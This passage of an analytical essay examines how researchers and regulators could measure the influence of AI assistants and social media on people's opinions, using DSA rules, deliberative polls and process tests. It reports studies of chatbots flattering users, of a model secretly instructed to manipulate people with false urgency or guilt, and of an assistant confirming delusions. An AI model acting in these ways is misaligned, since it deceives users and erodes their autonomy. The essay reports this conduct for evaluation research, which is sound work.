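Researchers can answer a broader question with staggered rollouts, because these bring a system to people who haven't had it. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that got it earlier with those that got it later, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Whole campuses gained access together, so the comparison includes the effects of students' use on their classmates. ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day in 2022, so this method is hard to apply to it. Companies introduce some AI features one country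 at a time, but they choose the order, and the first countries may differ from the rest.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has banned social media accounts for children under 16. Researchers can compare children just below the age limit with those just above it, or Australian children with those in a similar country. Fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds go to school together, so the first comparison leaves out part of the effect of a whole age group losing its accounts. The second includes that effect, but also the effects of everything else that changed in only one of the two countries.

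Either comparison will underestimate the effect of leaving social media if many children keep their accounts. Teenagers who lost their accounts had often used social media for years, but the ban could become more informative with time. A child who was eight when it began will turn 16 in 2033, possibly without ever having had an account. She may still have used AI assistants throughout, because the ban covers only social media.

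### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors several things they would otherwise have to ask companies for. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like interests and behaviour.

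A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological or neutral. A platform could show everyone the most popular posts, and some of those would be popular because profiled feeds had promoted them. Users also choose such a feed, so auditors can't simply compare them with everyone else. But outside researchers can randomly assign volunteers to one without the company's help, as they did on X.

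The Act also requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on elections, children and mental well-being. The companies must pay for yearly independent audits of whether they comply with the Act. The Act covers risks "stemming from" the design, functioning or use of a service, but like the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it doesn't specify what the service should be compared with. A company could compare its feed with last year's, a rival's or no feed at all.

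The Act's rule on data access is probably the most useful one for measuring influence. Researchers approved by national regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks, and the Commission's detailed rules mention the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product. Researchers could examine experiments on millions of people that a company ran for its own purposes. But the Act doesn't oblige companies to run a particular experiment or keep a holdout group, so researchers can only request results from experiments that companies have run.

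It applies less clearly to assistants. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines. An assistant that searches the web may qualify as a search engine, but much of what it does, such as advising someone about a dispute with her landlord, isn't search.

### Auditing an assistant

Few of these designs work for assistants without changes. Amplification is the hardest to adapt, because an assistant writes its answer instead of choosing from a list of posts. A question like "Is rent control a good idea?" has no equivalent of a chronological feed to use as a baseline, so an auditor can only compare one way of answering with another.

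Bots work better, but they are harder to use with assistants than with video feeds. A bot on YouTube can follow a rule such as "take the top recommendation", while a bot talking to an assistant has to write replies that affect the next answer. Auditors could replay a real user's messages, but these may no longer make sense once the assistant answers differently. They could have another language model play the user, but would then be measuring how two AI systems influence each other. A safer method is to copy a real conversation up to some point and compare only the next answer.

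Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, vary the data a system has about its users instead of removing the system. Their reachability metric measures how likely a user is to receive a certain recommendation if she changes a limited number of her past ratings in the way that most favours it. If a job seeker would never see nursing jobs, whatever ratings she changed, the system gives her little control. Their stability metric measures how much a user's recommendations could change if a few other users' data were different.

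To test an assistant with a memory, an auditor could ask it the same question about rent control from 100 accounts whose stored history describes a tenant and 100 whose history describes a landlord. If 80 of the first group and 30 of the second get an answer in favour of rent control, the history has made a difference of 50 percentage points. Nobody has to give up AI for this test, and other assistants don't affect it. But it measures only what the assistant writes, so researchers still need human participants to learn whether the answers change anyone's mind.

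Auditors could measure AI's influence with a holdout group, if a provider kept one. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any provider does, because companies seldom publish their internal experiments. Withholding a whole assistant from 1% of people would achieve little, since most of them would use a rival's. It would make more sense to withhold a single feature. A provider could leave memory off for a random 1% of new users for several years, then survey both that group and a sample of the other new users. A search company could do the same with AI summaries.

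Such a group would cost the company little and be much more informative than an experiment lasting a few weeks, though it would still measure only the effect of a single system. Surveying people on their politics without telling them they are in an experiment also raises an ethical question, but telling them the feature exists could lead more of them to use a rival's product.

### Comparing versions

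*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticises studies of social media for producing findings too broad to show companies or regulators what to change, such as the average effect of quitting a platform. Comparing two versions of one system, such as assistant A with and without its false deadline, tests a specific change and doesn't require a group without AI.

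*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes an experiment on a site that imitated YouTube. After each video they watched or skipped, participants chose from four recommended videos. In one version of the site, three of the four usually took the same political side as the last video, and in the other version two did. As the title indicates, the choice of version had little effect on polarization. Participants could watch up to five videos, so the result applies to a single session. For that session, the experiment directly tests whether more balanced recommendations would make viewers less polarized, which YouTube's designers could want to know.

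The main practical obstacle is that differences between versions can be very small. With two equal groups, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations need roughly

15.7 / d²

people in each. For a difference of 0.03 that is about 17,400 per group. An outside team with 1,500 participants can reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more, while a company that tests two versions on a million users each can detect 0.004, provided it can measure the outcome for all of them. A shift of 0.03 would still matter if it affected the political views of hundreds of millions of people, so regulators need either the companies' own test results or the power to order such tests.

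Comparing versions released years apart also requires someone to keep the old ones. This is nearly impossible for a feed, because its recommendations depend on what people post and click at the time. An assistant is easier to preserve, because a provider that stores the model's files, its instructions and the software that runs it can run it again years later, although the web pages it searches will have changed. Auditors could then randomly assign volunteers to the 2026 assistant or its latest successor and measure which changes their views on, say, rent control more.

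## Standards that replace the missing comparison

Comparing two versions of an assistant shows which one changes people's views more, but not whether either change is acceptable. If the 2026 version raises support for rent control by 4 points and its successor raises it by 6, the successor may be more manipulative or just better informed. Some researchers therefore pick a kind of influence that most people accept, such as a well-run public debate, and use its effects as a reference. Others use process tests to examine how an assistant changed someone's mind. Neither approach requires a comparison group that lives without AI.

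### Public debate as the reference

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens rates policy proposals, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then rates the proposals again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s, and organisers have since run more than 150 of these polls. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using the changes of opinion in these polls to judge AI's influence.

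The researchers took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. About three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. Nobody had instructed the models to persuade.

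After about ten minutes of discussion, a typical rating had moved by 0.94 points on the questions about US policy and by 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of that movement is probably people giving different answers when asked the same question twice. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI, and the link was statistically significant for both sets of questions. The control group showed no such link, so the match came from discussing the topic rather than from simply chatting with an AI.

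On the US policy questions, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Opinions spread out slightly after the AI conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that flattery explains the difference from the polls, since a chatbot may agree with a user more readily than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

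Deliberation by a random sample of people can serve as a standard because people who disagree about rent control, for example, can still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to make up one's mind. They don't have to settle in advance which way opinion should move. Participants also learn facts they would otherwise miss, and they change their minds mostly because of reasons they accept. But experts still choose what goes into the briefing, the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and another random sample might have changed its views differently.

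A match with the polls is only limited evidence that an AI's influence is benign, because a correlation ignores shifts that are the same for every proposal. Suppose three proposals would each raise a tax, and two invented models change support for them as follows:

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change with model 1 | Change with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | +1 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Wealth tax | 0 | 0 | +2 |
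| Fuel tax | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

The opinion shifts produced by both models correlate perfectly with those in the poll, but the second model increases support for every tax, including the one that citizens liked less after discussing it. An auditor would therefore have to compare the size of the shifts as well as their pattern.

In their essay *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn developers not to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern, but they don't consider a perfect correlation ideal. A model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, and it could also do better than a poll by supplying a fact that the briefing left out.

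The control group in this study had to avoid one topic for ten minutes, which is much easier than avoiding AI. But the method can only be used to judge the latest conversation. If earlier AI use had already moved participants' views by 10 points, their first ratings would include that shift and the benchmark would not detect it.

### A human tutor as the reference

*Constructive Alignment* uses a reference in a different way, to limit how far a system may shift a person's preferences. The reference varies with the setting and can be a human tutor in education. In simpler notation, this "bounded influence" rule is

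gap(t) = distance between her expected preferences at time t with the AI and with the reference

gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time, and B is a budget for the whole period. Suppose δ = 5 and B = 15, and a program teaches mathematics to a girl whose interest in it starts at 50 on a 100-point scale.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Sum of gaps |
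|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest with the program | 55 | 58 | 60 | |
| Interest with a human tutor | 52 | 54 | 56 | |
| Interest with no teaching | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| Gap from the tutor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Gap from no teaching | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 |

The program passes when compared with a tutor but fails when compared with no teaching. The tutor is the more sensible comparison, because parents hire tutors partly to make children more interested.

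Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, an unchanging gap of 4 points would use 4 more points of the budget each month, and the program would break the limit in the fifth month even though it had no new effect. The limit δ is meant to restrict how fast preferences change, but it restricts the size of the gap, so it allows a 4-point jump overnight just as it allows a slow drift. Because the rule compares expected preferences, a system equally likely to raise someone's support for a party by 20 points or lower it by 20 would have a gap of zero.

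The paper acknowledges that comparing with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction. In such cases a system may need to change her preferences a great deal. A human tutor can be a poor guide too, if he is a bad one. Whoever picks the reference has to defend it as a good influence, just as Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberation. (The random feed that Carroll's team used is harder to defend this way, since few people would choose to form their tastes at random.)

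Human tutors may also start to plan their lessons with AI. The influence that a program matches when it matches these tutors would then come partly from AI.

### References frozen in the past

One way to keep AI out of a reference is to take it from a time before AI was common. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company tracks dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI uses Version 2 (April 2025) to judge whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents each model in a series from passing because it adds little to the one before. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the Preparedness Framework as still existing, but that alone doesn't establish that the company has kept the 2021 date.

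OpenAI does not apply this test to influence on opinions. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion risks separately, for instance by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

The 2021 comparison gets harder to carry out every year. Testers would need people who work only with 2021 tools, but search engines now include AI summaries, and novices may have learned some biology from a chatbot. Testers could instead rely on old results if somebody had measured the right task in 2021.

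Trends from before ChatGPT have a similar problem. Suppose the use of a word was growing by 1 to 3% a year before 2022. Starting from 100 uses, researchers would expect 101 to 103 after one year without AI, but 110 to 134 after ten. An effect of AI that was obvious at first could become impossible to distinguish from the trend. The study of "delve" in podcasts partly avoided this by comparing the word with a mix of other words. The proportions of the mix date from before ChatGPT, but the use of those words continues to reflect ordinary changes in speech. However, the longer chatbots are in use, the more likely AI is to have affected those words too.

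A reference can also be a fixed collection of human answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of the *Science* experiments on flattering chatbots, used one. It reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. Part of this comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

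The human answers to 3,027 general requests for advice came from Reddit and advice columnists, and they endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which apparently means percentage points. All these rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the action. A typical model endorsed or criticised the action in only 885 of its replies to the general requests.

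Tappin objects to this reference, as he did to the non-flattering chatbot, because without a chatbot, few people would take their quarrels to anonymous strangers or columnists. If friends would endorse 60% of the behaviour in those Reddit posts, someone who asks a chatbot instead of a friend would hear less flattery.

This is a good objection to using the 49% as a measure of how chatbots have changed people's lives. It matters less if the Reddit verdicts serve as a standard of impartial judgment, since friends are often partial. But anyone who uses the verdicts that way has to explain why this forum is a suitable standard. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that it is. They write in a 2025 preprint of the study that the human answers probably reflect American norms, and that they were measuring how common flattery is, not defining how a model should behave.

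The study's findings about the effects of flattery depend less on Reddit, because participants were randomly assigned to one of two kinds of reply. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, the effects were about the same whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI.

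Deliberative polls go out of date too. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They expect many of the topics they kept to need new polls soon, so they ask for a steady supply. They also plan to test each new model on simulated users first, and to recruit people only if the simulation shows something unusual. That would be much cheaper, but a simulation that reproduces how people reacted in 2025 could miss later changes in how they react.

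New polls would no longer be free of AI, since the citizens, the experts and the people who write the briefings may all use it. New answers on Reddit may also come from chatbots. This is a problem for estimating what AI has changed, because that requires a reference without AI, and only old data can provide one. But a discussion in which people used AI can still be used to judge whether an influence is good, as long as the materials were balanced and the participants heard from people who disagreed with them.

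### Three accounts of manipulation

Process tests assume that some ways of changing a mind are wrong whatever the result, but philosophers disagree about which ones. One common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal messages, which change what people want without giving them anything to think about, but it doesn't fit many of the clearest cases of manipulation. If an assistant falsely tells a man that an offer on a savings plan ends at midnight, and he buys the plan because of that, he is still reasoning, but from a false premise.

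The philosopher Robert Noggle, who surveys these theories in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, has an account that covers the lie. In his view, a manipulator tries to put someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. Deciding whether a state is faulty is easy for a belief about a deadline but much harder for guilt. If a chatbot makes a man feel guilty about not calling his mother, whether it manipulated him depends on whether he ought to have called.

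In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that steers people's decisions without their awareness, usually by exploiting some weakness. This definition fits the autocomplete experiments, where most participants denied that the suggestions had affected them. It fits open pressure less well, because a woman may see that her companion chatbot is trying to make her feel bad about logging off and stay anyway.

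Michael Klenk disagrees with them in a 2022 paper, *(Online) manipulation: Sometimes hidden, always careless*. He argues that a manipulator wants to produce some effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reasons for it. On this account, the chatbot that pleads with its user is manipulative if it would use whatever keeps her online. But so is a feed that picks articles only for clicks and happens to pick an excellent one. Its reader has learned something true from good arguments, and it seems odd to say that the article manipulated her. Klenk's standard applies to how the feed selects articles, which may be a fair target for a regulator, but failing that standard doesn't show that this reader was wronged.

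### Manipulative language and changed minds

Researchers at Google DeepMind have measured both how often an AI uses manipulative methods and how often it changes minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly given the goal of steering them to one side. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The control group read cards that favoured one side.

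The team used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attacks on outsiders. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% without those instructions.

If techniques like these are what change people's minds, the first group should have changed its views more. But on public policy, the only subject where the team counted cues, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of AI conversation, though both beat the cards on several measures. On the other subjects, the explicit instructions clearly affected some outcomes. They strengthened more people's existing views about the investments and led more people to switch to the other supplement.

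The rates per reply exaggerate how different the policy conversations were. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently in each of five replies, about 84% of the conversations with manipulative instructions and 37% of the others would contain at least one. So many people in the second group probably encountered some manipulation too. A nonsignificant result also doesn't prove that the two conditions were equally effective.

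Individual cues also had mixed associations with changes of belief. People were more likely to change their views in the intended direction if their conversations included attacks on outsiders, and less likely if the conversations included appeals to fear or guilt. The model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that those appeals backfire.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure methods and results separately. This seems right, because each measure misses cases that the other detects. Measuring methods can detect a model's failed attempt to frighten someone into a purchase, and a company can do this before releasing the model. But a low count of manipulative cues doesn't show that a model has little influence.

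Their measure of results also depends on what the AI is compared with. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. This may be one reason the AI seemed less effective on health than on the other subjects. In one comparison, the AI strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

### What conversation records can show

Laboratory conversations may differ from those people have at home. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Language models read and classified the conversations to protect privacy.

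Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a chat transcript seldom shows someone's authentic values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over a moral decision.

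| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action that didn't fit their values | 0.018% |

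These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The most common way of distorting beliefs was to agree with what users already thought, and outright invention was rare. In one group of cases, users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

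The figures are rough. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "severe" case rated "moderate" as a success.

The study can't show how much Claude changed anyone. Suppose a man already believes that his neighbours are spying on him, and Claude tells him he is right. That may strengthen his belief, or he might have stayed just as convinced without it. The records show that Claude gave a bad answer, which is enough reason to fix it, but they don't show how the answer affected him. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what a person did the next day. They think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell Claude, and some never notice that anything went wrong.

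Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that had the potential to disempower them. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began to leave ratings.

Judging AI's influence by a person's authentic values still raises the problem of what she would have valued if she had never used AI. Someone who regrets a message because it doesn't sound like her is comparing it with values she recognises as her own. If she had talked to assistants since childhood, they might have shaped those values, and she would have less reason to regret the message. Fewer regrets in future records could therefore mean that assistants had improved or that people had grown used to them.

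### Do process tests avoid counterfactuals?

Some process tests need no counterfactual. An auditor can find out whether an assistant lied about a deadline just by looking up when the offer ends. The auditor doesn't need to know what the customer would have done otherwise, or how many other assistants told him the same lie.

"Bypassing reason" is less simple, because it seems to imply that the person's reason would otherwise have done something. The charge does imply that the message would have worked whether or not there were good reasons for the view, but it need not imply that the person would otherwise have reached a different conclusion. If a subliminal message made the woman support rent control, it would bypass her reason even if she would have supported it anyway after a week of reading.

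Researchers can test whether an assistant's persuasion depends on the merit of its recommendations without needing a group that avoids AI. Suppose an assistant recommends a good savings plan to 100 people and, using the same style of argument, a bad one to another 100. If 40 people buy the good plan and 38 buy the bad one, the method works almost regardless of merit. If only 10 buy the bad one, the buyers' judgment evidently plays a large part. In a real experiment, nobody should lose money. The test still relies on a counterfactual, but one that researchers can create by changing the message. Klenk's account allows a similar test of the system itself, in which researchers could check whether an assistant switches to misleading arguments as soon as those persuade better.

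The savings test still takes place in a world with AI. If customers ask a second assistant whether the plan is any good, they may reject the bad plan partly because of its advice. The test would then show that people with access to AI can tell the plans apart, but not that they could do so alone. Whether that is good enough depends on how much people ought to be able to judge for themselves, and an experiment can't settle that question.

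*Constructive Alignment* includes another rule, that a person's factual errors should not be expected to increase while she uses a system. An auditor could test her knowledge in January and again in June, without an AI-free comparison. But if her newspaper misled her in March, her assistant would break the rule even if she had never asked it about the subject. To separate the newspaper's influence from the assistant's, the auditor would still have to ask what would have happened without the assistant.

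Process tests almost entirely miss honest influence on a large scale. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant that gives accurate and open arguments about rent control, and their average support rises by 3 points. The assistant has not bypassed anyone's reason, hidden anything or been careless about reasons, but it could decide a close referendum. Tappin thinks that a chatbot which changes votes with accurate evidence and reasonable arguments is not obviously harmful, which is plausible for a single conversation. Across a whole country, though, even an honest assistant has to choose which true things to mention. If there are ten sound arguments on each side and room for four, it can give three for and one against, or the reverse, without saying anything false. An auditor still needs a reference, such as the briefing for a deliberative poll, to decide which mix is fair.

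Honest advisers also make mistakes, and it matters whether they make the same ones. If the errors of n advisers each have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 advisers make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1 point, because most of the errors cancel out. With a correlation of 0.78, about what one study found among three language models' forecasts, it is 8.8 points. A country that gets its advice from similar assistants could therefore be wrong by nearly as much as a single adviser, even if every conversation passes every process test.

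Hewitt and colleagues found that their six models changed people's views in much the same way, which they call encouraging. The similarity suggests that none of the six had a slant of its own. But if the models share a mistake, people who switch between them will probably not escape it. A new deliberative poll could reveal the mistake if the experts who advise the citizens have not learned it from the same models.
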